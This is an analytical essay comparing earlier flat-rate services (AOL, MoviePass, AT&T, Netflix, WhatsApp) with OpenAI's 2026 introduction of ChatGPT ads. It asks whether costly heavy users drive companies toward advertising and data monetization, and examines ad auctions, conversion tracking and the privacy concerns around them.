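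This is some evidence against the idea that losses lead companies to monetize data, because companies first used a more direct way to deal with the losses. It isn't conclusive, since a company could raise prices for heavy users and look for advertisers at the same time. Executives would also have little reason to say publicly that ads on a free chatbot were paying for other people's coding agents.

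Metering most clearly breaks the link between heavy use and the pressure to find other income, because customers who pay at least the cost of each extra token leave no loss for others to cover. GitHub moved its monthly personal plans close to that point in June, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the same with large business customers. Subscribers on the labs' personal plans can still use far more than their fee covers. Competition has made those losses harder to remove, so some of the pressure could remain.

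OpenAI's recent choices suggest that it could tolerate the financial pressure from heavy users. In October it doubled allowances on the $100 and $500 plans, which probably have many of its heaviest personal users, and left the $20 plan unchanged. It probably would not have made those plans more generous if losses on heavy subscribers had been forcing it to look for money elsewhere.

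## What did earlier flat-rate services do?

AI companies have sold subscriptions for only a few years, and some of their price changes are a few weeks old. Enough time has passed to see what happened to older flat-rate services. AOL, MoviePass and AT&T's mobile network all sold unlimited or nearly unlimited use for a fixed fee, and heavy users cost them a lot. Netflix and WhatsApp also charged fixed fees, and although one more film or message cost them almost nothing, both eventually carried ads. If losses on heavy users push companies toward advertising, ads should have come mainly to the services where heavy use was expensive.

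### AOL gives up its meter

In 1996 America Online (AOL) was the largest American online service. Members dialed in over a telephone line, and most of AOL's revenue came from their monthly fees and hourly charges. From July of that year, a light user paid $9.95 a month for five hours and a heavier user paid $19.95 for 20, and each extra hour cost $2.95 on either plan (Stohr, Viswanathan and White, *America Online Inc*, 1999).

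Heavy users were AOL's best customers under this system. In *Keyword*, a Wired article from that December, Rose credited members whose monthly bills ran to three figures with keeping the company profitable. On the 20-hour plan, a member's bill reached $100 after about 47 hours, or a little over an hour and a half a day. But Microsoft's MSN, AT&T and other rivals had begun to sell unlimited access for $19.95, so that member could save $80 a month by leaving. AOL matched the price on December 1. If the member stayed and spent as many hours online as before, AOL collected $80 a month less and still had to pay for the same connection.

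AOL didn't expect extra use to be a problem. *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* (Wettlaufer, 1996) reports that the company told investors that November it was moving traffic to its own network, where additional hours cost very little. Sundararajan's theory of flat pricing uses a similar assumption, which holds only while there are spare modems.

AOL also switched members to the new plan unless they told it not to, according to CNNfn's *AOL pricing draws fire* (1996). Its chairman, Steve Case, mentioned this well down in his letter to them. AOL said it wanted to keep its phone lines from filling up with requests, since few callers had asked for the cheaper plan, which was $4.95 for three hours. After 17 state attorneys general complained, AOL let members choose their plan and gave refunds to those who switched back.

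Use then grew far beyond the company's forecasts. The first three figures below are from Wettlaufer's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* (1997), and the last is from InternetNews' *CompuServe Restructures, Lays Off 500; AOL Hikes Price*.

| Period | Hours per member per month |
|---|---|
| July to September 1996 | about 7 |
| October to December 1996 | a little over 10 |
| February 1997 | about 17 |
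| Early 1998 | more than 23 |

In the earlier worked example, a flat fee still earned more than metered pricing when use doubled, but not when it tripled. Use of AOL more than tripled. Growth had already sped up in October, before the flat rate began, so the price wasn't the only cause. AOL had just released better software, and the web was growing quickly.

### Busy signals and refunds

In January 1997, AOL had 7.5 million members but could connect only 250,000 of them at once, and many got busy signals for hours. Those who got through had good reason to stay connected. Stohr and colleagues describe special programs that kept the line open while users worked on something else or slept. This made the shortage worse for everyone else.

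On average, though, the system was only a little over half full. Members spent 102 million hours online in December, which works out at about 137,000 people connected at any moment. The trouble came at peak hours. An extra hour online cost AOL next to nothing at four in the morning, but in the evening it kept somebody else out. AOL looked for ways to move people to quieter hours, and it introduced a timer that prompted members after 45 minutes to confirm they were still there and disconnected anyone who didn't answer within ten minutes.

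WRAL's *AG Announces Agreement with AOL* reports a settlement with 36 states that gave dissatisfied members up to $39.90, the price of two months' service. Wettlaufer adds that members who had spent more than 15 hours online couldn't claim the main refund. The money therefore went to people whom the heavy users had crowded out. AOL set aside $24 million for the refunds.

AOL lost $155 million in the last quarter of 1996, but heavy use directly caused only a small part of this. The loss included the refunds and a $74 million charge for reorganizing the business. The rest, about $55 million, was roughly what AOL had forecast in October, when it also began to record marketing costs immediately instead of spreading them over two years. Its gross margin fell from 46.2% to 40.1%, and AOL attributed about 2.5 percentage points of that to connection time, or about $10 million on revenue of $409 million.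 Unlimited pricing applied for only one month of the quarter, so its full cost was higher.

AOL was already spending $350 million on expansion to relieve the shortage. It now also rented 50,000 modems from other companies, which it expected to add $10 million to $15 million to its costs in the next quarter. Anthropic similarly rented computing at short notice and at a higher price in the summer of 2026. AOL also stopped most of its marketing for a while, but it did not cap unlimited use.

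### Did the flat rate bring AOL its advertising?

AOL seems at first to fit the claim well. It adopted a flat price, use rose sharply, and income from advertising and commerce grew about eighteenfold in three years. The table compares the same quarter of each year. The first two rows come from America Online (1997) and the others from America Online's filing for early 1999. The last two rows include some other income.

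| January to March | Advertising and commerce | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | about $15 million | $312 million | 5% |
| 1997 | $61 million | $456 million | 13% |
| 1998 | $142 million | $757 million | 19% |
| 1999 | $275 million | $1,253 million | 22% |

Much of AOL's early revenue beyond subscriptions came from selling merchandise. In the last quarter of 1996, it sold about $26 million worth of merchandise and only $11 million worth of advertising.

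The order of events fits less well, because America Online (AOL) had chosen advertising before it had any losses from unlimited use to recover. Its *Form 10-K* (1996), filed two months before the flat rate began, said that revenue came "increasingly from advertising" and merchandise, and listed "alternative revenue models" as part of its strategy. The Motley Fool's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* (1997) says that AOL had announced flat pricing and a heavier reliance on advertising as parts of one plan.

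AOL's flat rate was partly a way to attract advertising. The company told investors that unlimited pricing raised its "ratings," television's term for audience size, and that it could sell the larger audience to advertisers. Shopping benefited too, since members no longer paid about $3 an hour to browse an online store. The Motley Fool's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* describes this as the company's business model. If that is right, the pursuit of advertising partly led to the flat rate, which is the reverse of the claim, because a company that wants an audience has a reason to stop charging people by the hour.

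Flat pricing created one direct need for ads. AOL had paid the publishers on its service by how long members spent reading their pages, which it could no longer afford once those hours brought in no extra revenue. It renegotiated the contracts at a cost of roughly $25 million and asked the publishers to make room on their pages for ads that either side could sell.

Heavy use also gave AOL a continuing reason to seek more income. In February 1998 it announced a price rise to $21.95. "Each additional minute our members spend online adds to our cost," said Case, the head of the company, according to InternetNews. He said advertising and commerce were growing but couldn't yet cover the growth in use. Case thus tied new income to the cost of unlimited use, which none of the AI companies' announcements about heavy users did. But he was talking about the average member, whose time online had risen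 from seven hours to 23, rather than a few extreme users.

The price rise could recover only a little of the lost revenue per hour. In the summer of 1996, the average member had paid $16.86 for about seven hours, or $2.41 an hour. For a member who used 23 hours, the old flat price worked out to 87 cents an hour and the new one to 95 cents.

AOL also tried to earn money from its members' personal data. In July 1997 it planned to give their telephone numbers to telemarketers, along with demographic profiles and shopping habits bought from other companies. Kalish (1997) reports in *AOL Admits It Was Out of Line* that the company had earlier told members it wouldn't give out their numbers. Members jammed its phone lines, New York's attorney general attacked the plan on television, and AOL dropped it within a day. It considered having its own staff make the sales calls instead, and it continued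 to rent out members' names and postal addresses. The plan came about eight months after the switch to flat pricing, so it may have been a response to rising costs, but it was also a natural next step for a company that already rented out mailing lists.

One test of the claim is whether a company cuts back on ads once its losses are under control. By 1999, the cost of connecting people was no longer a serious problem. Stohr and colleagues put basic telecommunications at $2 to $3 per subscriber per month, and in the first quarter of that year advertising and commerce brought in about $5 per subscriber per month. AOL still sold as many ads as it could, and in 2001 it raised its monthly price again, to $23.90.

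AOL's later advertising figures are less useful as evidence. The SEC (2005), which regulates the American stock market, alleged that from mid-2000 the company had inflated its ad revenue by giving other firms the money to buy ads. Its parent, Time Warner, paid a $300 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. It also agreed to remove about $500 million of ad revenue from its accounts, in addition to $190 million it had already removed.

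AOL made its biggest move toward advertising in August 2006, when it gave away the email accounts and software that had been reserved for paying members. It did this because it was losing subscribers of every kind, and by then how long the remaining ones stayed online hardly mattered. CBS News' *New AOL Strategy* reports that people were moving to faster connections from cable and phone companies, and that AOL's American subscribers had fallen from 26.7 million to 17.7 million in under four years. AOL hoped to keep showing these people ads after they stopped paying.

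### MoviePass and its most frequent customers

In 2017, MoviePass began offering one cinema visit a day for $9.95 a month. It had to buy each ticket, usually at full price. If a ticket cost $9, a customer who went once a month earned the company 95 cents, and one who went four times lost it about $26. To cover that loss, MoviePass needed 28 customers who went once a month, or three who never went.

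MoviePass was a reseller, like GitHub and Cursor before they began metering, which put it in a harder position than AOL or OpenAI. AOL could lower its cost per hour by fitting more callers onto a bigger network, but a cinema charges as much for the thousandth ticket as for the first.

Prosecutors say that Theodore Farnsworth, who ran MoviePass's parent company, Helios and Matheson Analytics, and Mitchell Lowe, who ran MoviePass, told investors that MoviePass's flat-rate plan could at least break even on fees alone, and that Helios could use artificial intelligence to make money from subscribers' data. In its 2022 indictment, the Justice Department called the plan's price a temporary gimmick to attract subscribers and raise the share price. The department also says the claim about data was false. Farnsworth pleaded guilty to fraud in January 2025.

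MoviePass therefore promised data income along with its low price, rather than as a later response to losses from heavy users, and the promise helped justify the price to investors. The income never came, and even a real data business would have struggled to cover the losses. In early 1997, AOL had 8 million members and one of the best audiences on the early internet, yet it earned only about $2.50 per member per month from advertising and commerce. That was a tenth of what MoviePass would have needed from a customer who saw four films in a month.

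MoviePass made it harder for frequent customers to use the service. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, described three methods in a 2021 complaint. The company canceled users' passwords and falsely told them that it had detected suspicious activity. The National Law Review's *Now Playing at the FTC* reports that this was done to the 75,000 heaviest users, and the FTC alleged that chief executive Mitch Lowe personally chose how many to target. MoviePass also required subscribers to submit photos of their ticket stubs through an app that didn't always work, which locked thousands out. The third method was a set of "trip wires" that blocked groups of customers, mostly those who saw more than three films a month, once the group's combined cost passed a certain amount.

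The third method was a kind of usage limit. Openly limiting customers to three films a month would have saved the company a similar amount without deceiving anyone, but it would also have revealed that the company wasn't really providing the film-a-day plan it was selling.

MoviePass borrowed $5 million when it couldn't pay its bills, but it still shut down in 2019, according to BuzzFeed News. A breach that year exposed the financial information of about 28,000 customers, according to State AG Report. The FTC alleged that the company had left a database of personal information unencrypted while promising customers that it protected their data. The FTC (2021) finalized the settlement in October. It required no payment to customers because both companies had filed for bankruptcy. No court tested the allegations because the companies settled.

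### AT&T slows down one group and tracks another

AT&T sold early smartphone owners unlimited mobile data for about $30 a month. People first used their phones mostly for email but soon began watching video, which took up more of the capacity shared by everyone near a mobile mast. From 2011, AT&T throttled heavy users, cutting their connection speed once they had used a certain amount of data in a month. The FTC alleged that this could happen after as little as two gigabytes and affected more than 3.5 million customers. KTVU's *AT&T to pay $60M in settlement over allegations it misled customers* reports that some speeds fell by nearly 90%.

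A monthly threshold is a crude way to relieve a crowded network, because it counts two gigabytes downloaded at three in the morning the same as two downloaded when the network is busiest. But it is effective at making an old unlimited plan less attractive to its heaviest users.

The FTC sued AT&T in 2014, and the company settled five years later for $60 million, or about $17 for each affected customer. The settlement allows AT&T to slow customers' data as long as it tells them prominently. Magistrate Judge Tse's ruling on Claude's limits made a similar distinction.

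AT&T also found a way to earn money from customers' browsing, but on a different product. In late 2013, it began selling fast fiber connections in Austin, Texas, for $70 a month to households that let it track the websites they visited and use the information to target ads. Households that refused paid $99. The $29 difference is one of the few prices a company has put on this kind of privacy, but it reflects what AT&T thought people would pay to avoid tracking. Advertisers may have been willing to pay much less for the data.

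A household that refused tracking paid the extra $29 however much it used the connection, so the charge did nothing to recover the cost of heavy use. Competition is a better explanation, because Google was bringing fiber service to Austin at $70 and the tracking let AT&T advertise the same price. AT&T ended the scheme in 2016 and gave everyone the lower rate. AT&T thus slowed the connections of mobile customers who used too much, but offered the trade of data for a discount to new broadband customers in a city where it faced a strong rival.

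### Netflix and WhatsApp

Netflix spends most of its money on making and licensing films and series, and it pays for them once, however many people watch. Each extra stream costs very little, so Netflix can afford subscribers who watch six hours a day. These subscribers are also probably less likely to cancel than those who watch less.

For years Netflix refused to show ads. Then it lost 200,000 subscribers in the first quarter of 2022 and nearly a million in the second, its first losses in more than a decade. Its chief executive, Reed Hastings, told investors in April that he was open to a cheaper plan with advertising. The plan went on sale in the United States in November for $6.99 a month, $3 less than the cheapest plan without ads.

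Netflix was making billions of dollars in profit at the time and had lost only about half a percent of its subscribers, but investors were alarmed that it had stopped growing. It had also estimated that more than 100 million households were using an account that somebody else paid for. It began making those households pay, and the ad plan gave them a cheap option. By the end of 2024, Netflix had over 300 million subscribers, about 80 million more than when its growth stopped. Because the two measures worked together, it's hard to say how much of that increase came from the ad plan.

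WhatsApp, the messaging app, charged even less. After a free first year, many users paid $1 a year. A text message takes almost no computing or network capacity, so the heaviest users cost the company only slightly more than the lightest. WhatsApp's founders often said they disliked advertising. In 2014, Facebook, which earned most of its revenue from advertising, bought the company.

In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped its subscription fee, saying that many people had no bank card and worried about losing touch with friends when their free year ended. It had almost a billion users and said it would look for income from businesses that wanted to reach their customers. That August it announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve ad targeting there. In June 2025 WhatsApp introduced ads in its tab for status updates and channels, which 1.5 billion people used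 each day, but kept them out of personal chats.

WhatsApp dropped its subscription first and introduced ads nine years later. Losses on heavy users can't explain this, because there were hardly any. A dollar a year from every user would have brought in about $1 billion annually, if people had been willing and able to pay, and Facebook could reasonably expect advertisers to pay far more to reach an audience of that size.

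### Does advertising follow heavy use?

Here are the cases together, with AOL and AT&T each counted twice because they did different things at different times or on different products.

| Service | Cost of extra use | What it did about heavy users | Advertising or use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 1996 | High at busy hours | Built capacity, later raised the price | Planned together with the flat rate |
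| MoviePass, 2017 | A full-price ticket | Obstructed them | Promised to investors, never earned |
| AT&T mobile, 2011 | High where the network was crowded | Slowed them down | Not part of the response |
| AT&T fiber, 2013 | Low | Nothing comparable | Tracking in exchange for a discount |
| AOL, 2006 | Low | Nothing comparable | Free services to attract ads as subscribers left |
| Netflix, 2022 | Very low | Nothing comparable | Ad plan after subscriber losses |
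| WhatsApp, 2016 to 2025 | Very low | Nothing comparable | Data sharing after the fee ended, ads nine years later |

Netflix and WhatsApp offer a rough comparison, since both ended up with advertising without having expensive heavy users. MoviePass and AT&T's mobile business show that a company with such users may restrict them, as GitHub and Anthropic did, rather than turn to advertising. Only AOL in the 1990s combined costly use with a large advertising business, and it had decided on the advertising beforehand.

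Slowing growth is a better explanation, at least for the timing. Netflix turned to ads within weeks of reporting its first loss of subscribers, and AOL gave its products away after losing a third of its subscribers. It doesn't explain WhatsApp's changes, because WhatsApp was still growing when it dropped its fee and had about 3 billion users when it introduced ads. WhatsApp also had an enormous number of users who paid nothing and an owner that already knew how to sell ads, but both had been true for years, so they can't explain why the ads arrived in 2025 rather than 2018.

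The evidence is also weak because these services are well known partly for the dramatic things that happened to them. A fairer test would start with a list of every large flat-rate service, including those that never carried ads. The health clubs described earlier charge a flat fee and make their money from members who stay at home, but nobody cites them in arguments about data. With so few cases, one judgment can also change the result. Of the three services with costly users, either one or none turned to advertising in response to heavy use, depending on whether Case's 1998 remarks are enough to count AOL's advertising in the 1990s as such a response.

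The cases also can't rule out that losses on heavy users sped up a change that was coming anyway. AOL might have sold fewer ads, or waited longer to sell them, if its members had kept using the service for only seven hours a month. The online advertising market was also growing quickly in those years, and any company with a large audience would probably have sold ads.

Heavy use raised AOL's costs but also gave it more to sell, because a member who stayed online for another hour could be shown another hour of ads and shops. These brought in about 16 cents an hour in early 1997. MoviePass got nothing similar from a customer watching a film, and OpenAI gets nothing similar from an unattended coding agent. AOL's experience suggests that ads will appear where people spend time reading answers, and that the heaviest users of AI will see very few of them.

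## Why did advertising come to AI chatbots?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to people on the free plan and the $8 Go plan in February 2026. By early December, the ads were earning money at an annual rate of $3 billion. Subscribers to the more expensive plans, where the heaviest users are, still saw no ads.

### From "last resort" to $3 billion a year

In a talk at Harvard in 2024, Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. He also said he hated ads and found the idea of combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling," according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. By November 2025 he was no longer "totally against" them. He still thought it would be "catastrophic" to let companies pay for a higher place in ChatGPT's recommendations, but he could accept ads that didn't affect them.

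OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, as it launched ChatGPT Go in the United States. Altman wrote on X that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay," and that he hoped ads could work for them. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected ad revenue in the "low billions" of dollars that year.

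OpenAI began testing ads on February 9 with logged-in adults in the United States. Early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, and media buyers heard prices of about $60 for every 1,000 times an ad appeared. The minimum later fell to $50,000, and OpenAI dropped it in May when it opened a self-service site for buying ads. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) put the company's goals at $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

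Ad sales then grew quickly. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer* gives an annual pace of $100 million in March. On August 31, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the pace had reached $1 billion. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, when the ads ran in 83 countries. In early December, Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the annual pace had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30. Nobody yet knows whether the higher figure will last, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

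All of these are run rates, which scale up a recent period to a full year. OpenAI's actual ad revenue for 2026 will be much lower. If the rate rose in a straight line between those dates and stays at $3 billion through December, OpenAI will take in a little under $900 million for the year, about a third of its $2.5 billion target. The target was already further off in August than the headlines suggested. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI had earned about $240 million by then and needed an average run rate of nearly $7 billion over the last four months to reach it.

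Advertising is also still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reports that total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in October, so ads made up about 6% of it even at the holiday peak.

The ads have spread to more countries, but *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, still excludes them from the more expensive plans (Plus, Pro and every Business plan).

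### How OpenAI chooses an ad

Ads in ChatGPT appear below the answer and are labeled as sponsored. For example, someone who asks about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit or a grocery delivery service (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

The advertiser supplies the text, an image and a web page to link to. It can also add "context hints" that describe conversations where its product would be relevant. These work more loosely than search advertising keywords, because OpenAI doesn't promise to show the ad in any particular conversation. Its system compares all this material with the topic and purpose of the current chat.

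When several ads fit, OpenAI runs what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It doesn't publish the formula, but in the usual form of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its expected relevance. The advertiser with the highest score wins and pays just enough to beat the next one. Suppose a furniture chain bids $5 per click and its ad has a 2% chance of being clicked, while a mattress shop bids $3 and its ad has a 4% chance. Their scores are 10 cents and 12 cents, so the mattress shop wins despite its lower bid. It pays $2.50 for a click, because 4% of $2.50 equals the furniture chain's score of 10 cents.

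The relevance weight gives OpenAI a financial reason to show ads that people want to click, and to learn as much as possible about what they will click on. OpenAI recommends maximum bids of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can instead pay for views or have the system target people likely to buy something, though many who choose this second option still pay per click.

The information OpenAI uses to choose ads depends on the user's country and settings. With personalization on, it can use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories and ads the user has viewed, while with personalization off, OpenAI says it uses only the current chat thread. OpenAI initially left personalized ads out of the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* described a version that used the question, a rough location and the type of device,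 and in which OpenAI asked people before making ads more personal. In the original American plan, personalization appeared to be on by default, which the consumer technology site Techlicious criticized because chats can contain sensitive information.

OpenAI doesn't show ads to people it believes are under 18. At launch it also kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. These rules cost it some revenue, since advertisers might pay well to reach someone who has just described a symptom.

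### What advertisers and OpenAI find out

OpenAI sends advertisers totals, such as how many people saw and clicked an ad, what the clicks cost and how many purchases followed, but doesn't let them read anyone's chats. But to count the purchases, it has to find out what people do after they leave ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced two tools for this, a tracking pixel and a connection between the advertiser's server and OpenAI's.

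A tracking pixel is a piece of code that the advertiser puts on its website. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes how it works:

1. Someone clicks an ad, and OpenAI adds a reference code to the end of the web address.
2. The pixel on the advertiser's site saves that code in a cookie.
3. When the person later buys something or fills in a form, the pixel reports the event to OpenAI along with the code.
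4. OpenAI matches the code to the original click and counts a sale for the ad.

The code can get lost, for instance when someone switches from a phone to a laptop. OpenAI therefore added a second method. It turned this on by default for new pixels and then, from August 17, for existing ones unless the advertiser opted out. The pixel looks for contact details that people type into the site's forms and turns them into a hash, a string of characters that is hard to convert back. The same email address always produces the same hash, so a company that already knows the address can compute the hash and recognize the person.

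Hashing hides the details from outsiders while still letting OpenAI match a purchase to one of its own users, which is the purpose of the method. The pixel is consistent with the company's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers, because most of the new information goes from advertisers to OpenAI. For example, OpenAI can learn that someone who asked about mattresses on Monday bought one on Thursday.

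Advertisers can also target people on their own lists. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that a business can upload a file of up to five million email addresses, phone numbers or Google advertising IDs for current or prospective customers, then limit a campaign to the people on it who use ChatGPT. The business can't see who matched or select individuals. OpenAI recommends an audience of at least 100,000, and PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users* reports a firm minimum of 25,000 matches, which makes it hard to target one person or a small group.

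A click on an ad can still reveal something about a conversation, even if no company hands over the transcript. If a jeweler's context hints mention marriage proposals, the jeweler can guess what a visitor who arrives through the ad was discussing. If the visitor fills in a form, the jeweler also learns their name. The guess may be wrong, because the hints don't fully determine where the ad appears.

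### Whose costs could the ads cover?

When OpenAI announced its $1 billion advertising run rate, it had more than a billion weekly users, so it was earning less than $1 per user per year, or about eight cents a month. At the December pace of $3 billion, spread over about 1.1 billion people who pay nothing, the figure is 23 cents a month. Go subscribers also see ads, so the true figure is slightly lower. AOL earned about eleven times as much per member in early 1997.

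Free users cost so little that even these amounts matter. PitchBook estimates that the average free user costs OpenAI about 27 cents a month, which would be $3.6 billion a year for 1.1 billion people. Ads would have covered 28% of that in August, 56% just before the holidays and 84% at the Cyber Monday pace. OpenAI also has to pay for the staff and computers that sell and place the ads, so these percentages somewhat overstate how close the free tier is to paying for itself.

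For heavy users, the gap is much too wide for ads to close. The table shows how many ads each kind of user would have to see or click to cover their cost, minus any fee they pay. It uses the early American price of six cents per view and $4 per click, the middle of the range OpenAI recommends. Both prices are generous, since ads usually sell for less in poorer countries and the winner of an auction often pays less than it bid. The costs assume a 75% margin on API prices, as before.

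| User | Monthly cost to cover | Ad views needed | Or clicks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average free user | $0.27 | 5 | 1 every 15 months |
| $100 subscriber who uses as much as Willison | $150 | 2,500 | 38 |
| $200 subscriber who uses the full allowance on Astra | $1,250 | 21,000 | 310 |

The last of these subscribers would have to see about 700 ads a day, even though unattended agents use most of the tokens. OpenAI would also have to put ads in a $200 product, and its buyers can easily afford to switch to a rival's.

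OpenAI can spend ad revenue on users other than those who saw the ads. At $3 billion a year, ads bring in $250 million a month, enough to cover the losses on 200,000 subscribers who use the full $200 allowance. But OpenAI would then have no ad revenue left for the free tier. For now, advertising helps the company mainly by offsetting what it spends on free users, which leaves more money for everything else, from research to generous plans for coders.

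OpenAI's target for 2030 is $100 billion a year. Spread across today's 1.1 billion free users, that would be about $7.60 each per month, nearly the price of Go and 28 times the estimated cost of serving them. That cost may rise as free users get better models and their own agents, but OpenAI still wouldn't need nearly that much just to keep its free tier going.

### Show an ad or win a subscriber?

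Ads can also cost a provider money if they drive away people who would have subscribed. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the provider decides whether to put an ad in each response to a free user. The ad earns money immediately if the person stays to read the answer. An answer without an ad brings in no immediate money, but it adds to the person's good experience with the service. As that experience builds up, the person becomes more likely to stay, and at a certain point they subscribe.

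The provider should show the ad when

A + β(V₁ − V₀) ≥ 0

A is the revenue the provider expects from this ad. V₁ is the future profit it expects from the person if it shows the ad, and V₀ is that profit if it doesn't. β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes future money count for less than money today. The cost of producing the answer doesn't appear, because the provider pays it either way.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this rule that the provider should show ads to people who don't mind them much, and on questions that advertisers pay a lot to appear beside. It should hold ads back when a good answer is likely to win someone over. Stronger competition also reduces the number of ads, since annoyed users can switch to another provider.

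The most relevant result for flat-rate plans concerns people who are about to subscribe. Suppose a free user would buy a $20 plan after one more answer without an ad, but would stay on the free plan if shown an ad. As a free user, they bring in 23 cents a month from ads and cost 27 cents, a loss of four cents. As a subscriber, they would cost $5 and leave a profit of $15, so the provider should clearly skip the ad.

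Changing the two costs has opposite effects:

| Monthly cost on free plan | Monthly cost on $20 plan | Gain from a new subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| $0.27 | $5 | $15.04 |
| $1.00 | $5 | $15.77 |
| $0.27 | $15 | $5.04 |
| $0.27 | $25 | −$4.96 |

If the free tier costs more to run, the provider has another reason to move people out of it, so it should show fewer ads to those who are nearly ready to pay. A new subscriber is worth less when the paid tier costs more to run, which gives the provider more reason to show the ad and leave the person on the free tier. In the last row, the provider loses money on the subscription and would rather keep a free user.

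Heavy use of paid plans could therefore lead to more advertising for a reason other than the need to cover losses. If agents made the typical $20 subscriber unprofitable, OpenAI would have less reason to protect free users from ads in the hope that they upgrade. In this example, though, the cost has to quadruple before the choice changes, and a provider that saw costs rising could tighten the plan's limits, as OpenAI did with Plus in August. Zhang and colleagues hold the plan's terms fixed and treat a subscription as permanent in their main analysis, so the provider in their model has fewer options than a real one.

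Zhang and colleagues also simulated 500 users over 20 periods under four policies. Showing ads on every answer brought in money early but drove users away and slowed subscription growth. Showing no ads produced the most subscribers and the least early revenue. The best policy adjusted the number of ads to each user's history. A provider that looked only one step ahead showed too many ads.

The simulation can't show that ads drive people away from ChatGPT, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that effect in their model. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. If users mind ads that little, the formula favors showing ads to most of them. Only about one in twelve weekly users pays for ChatGPT, and many of the rest may never come close to subscribing.

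OpenAI's system is cruder than the model in one respect, because it divides people by plan. Go subscribers have shown that they will pay, but they still see ads. Upgrading to Plus removes them, so the ads may help sell the $20 plan as well as earn money directly. In Zhang and colleagues' model, too, people who have seen more ads need less persuading to subscribe.

### Do the ads change answers or choices?

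OpenAI has promised that advertising won't influence what ChatGPT tells people. Asad Awan, its head of monetization, told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model," according to Axios. The promise is that one system writes the answer and a separate one picks an ad to go below it.

OpenAI's published results don't test that promise. People might trust ChatGPT and rarely dismiss its ads even if its recommendations had begun to favor advertisers, since few would notice. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times, from free accounts with and without ads, and count how often it recommended advertisers. OpenAI lets free users turn ads off, so outsiders could try this without having to compare different plans.

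OpenAI cites an online retailer whose ads were credited with three dollars of sales for each dollar spent over 28 days, but some of those buyers may have chosen the retailer without the ads. If it spent $10,000 on ads and two-thirds of the $30,000 in sales would have happened anyway, the ads added only $10,000 in sales, which would pay for the ads but not the goods. To measure the ads' effect, the retailer would have to withhold them from a random group of users and compare what the two groups bought. OpenAI also quotes a partner that found more than 80% of visitors from its ads were new customers, which is somewhat better evidence that the ads reach people the advertiser would have missed.

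Days before the August announcement, some advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*. Advertisers who get poor results will ask for better targeting, more prominent placement or lower prices, and OpenAI has already improved the targeting several times. In August it said it would look for ways for businesses to interact with people "in more native ways," which could make ads harder to tell from the rest of the conversation.

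Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as it began testing ads, wrote in the New York Times that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but doubted that later ones would, because the income would give the company a strong reason to override its own rules. As an alternative, she proposed that businesses using AI for valuable work pay a surcharge to fund free access for others.

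The targeting has expanded since then. In February, OpenAI matched ads with people's chats and their past responses to ads. By August it also offered custom audiences and, by default, matched contact details from web forms. So far this supports Hitzig's prediction about where the business was heading, but not the fear that advertisers would influence the answers.

Techlicious reported that OpenAI has also promised to always offer an ad-free paid plan and not to keep people scrolling just to show them more ads. A later section covers whether such promises are binding.

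### Why OpenAI went first

OpenAI says that the free and Go plans need a lot of computing and that ads help to pay for it. This explanation fits well with the choice it gives free users, who can turn the ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

This explanation fits Go less well. At a 75% margin, the $8 fee would pay for nearly 2,400 short questions a month at Sonnet's API prices, or about 80 a day. Go subscribers may also make images or use other costly features, but the fee should cover ordinary chat without ads. OpenAI probably wants to earn more from Go or make Plus look better by comparison.

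OpenAI has uses for the advertising revenue. In November 2025, Altman said the company was considering infrastructure commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public and has to justify a valuation of $852 billion, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says its advertising business has reached a $1 billion annualized revenue* (2026). Investors may value the prospect of a second large source of income more than the modest sum advertising brings in today.

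Heavy use by subscribers does little to explain the timing or placement of the ads. Altman said in January 2025 that Pro was losing money, but OpenAI didn't announce ads until a year later. It then kept extending them to more countries, both while cutting the usage allowance on the $200 plan and after restoring it.

Anthropic used its refusal to carry ads as a selling point. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, it ran commercials in which fictional chatbots interrupted personal conversations with sales pitches, under the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest," because OpenAI's ads appear below the answer and don't interrupt it. Anthropic has a smaller audience than OpenAI, so it gives up less ad revenue by refusing ads than OpenAI would.

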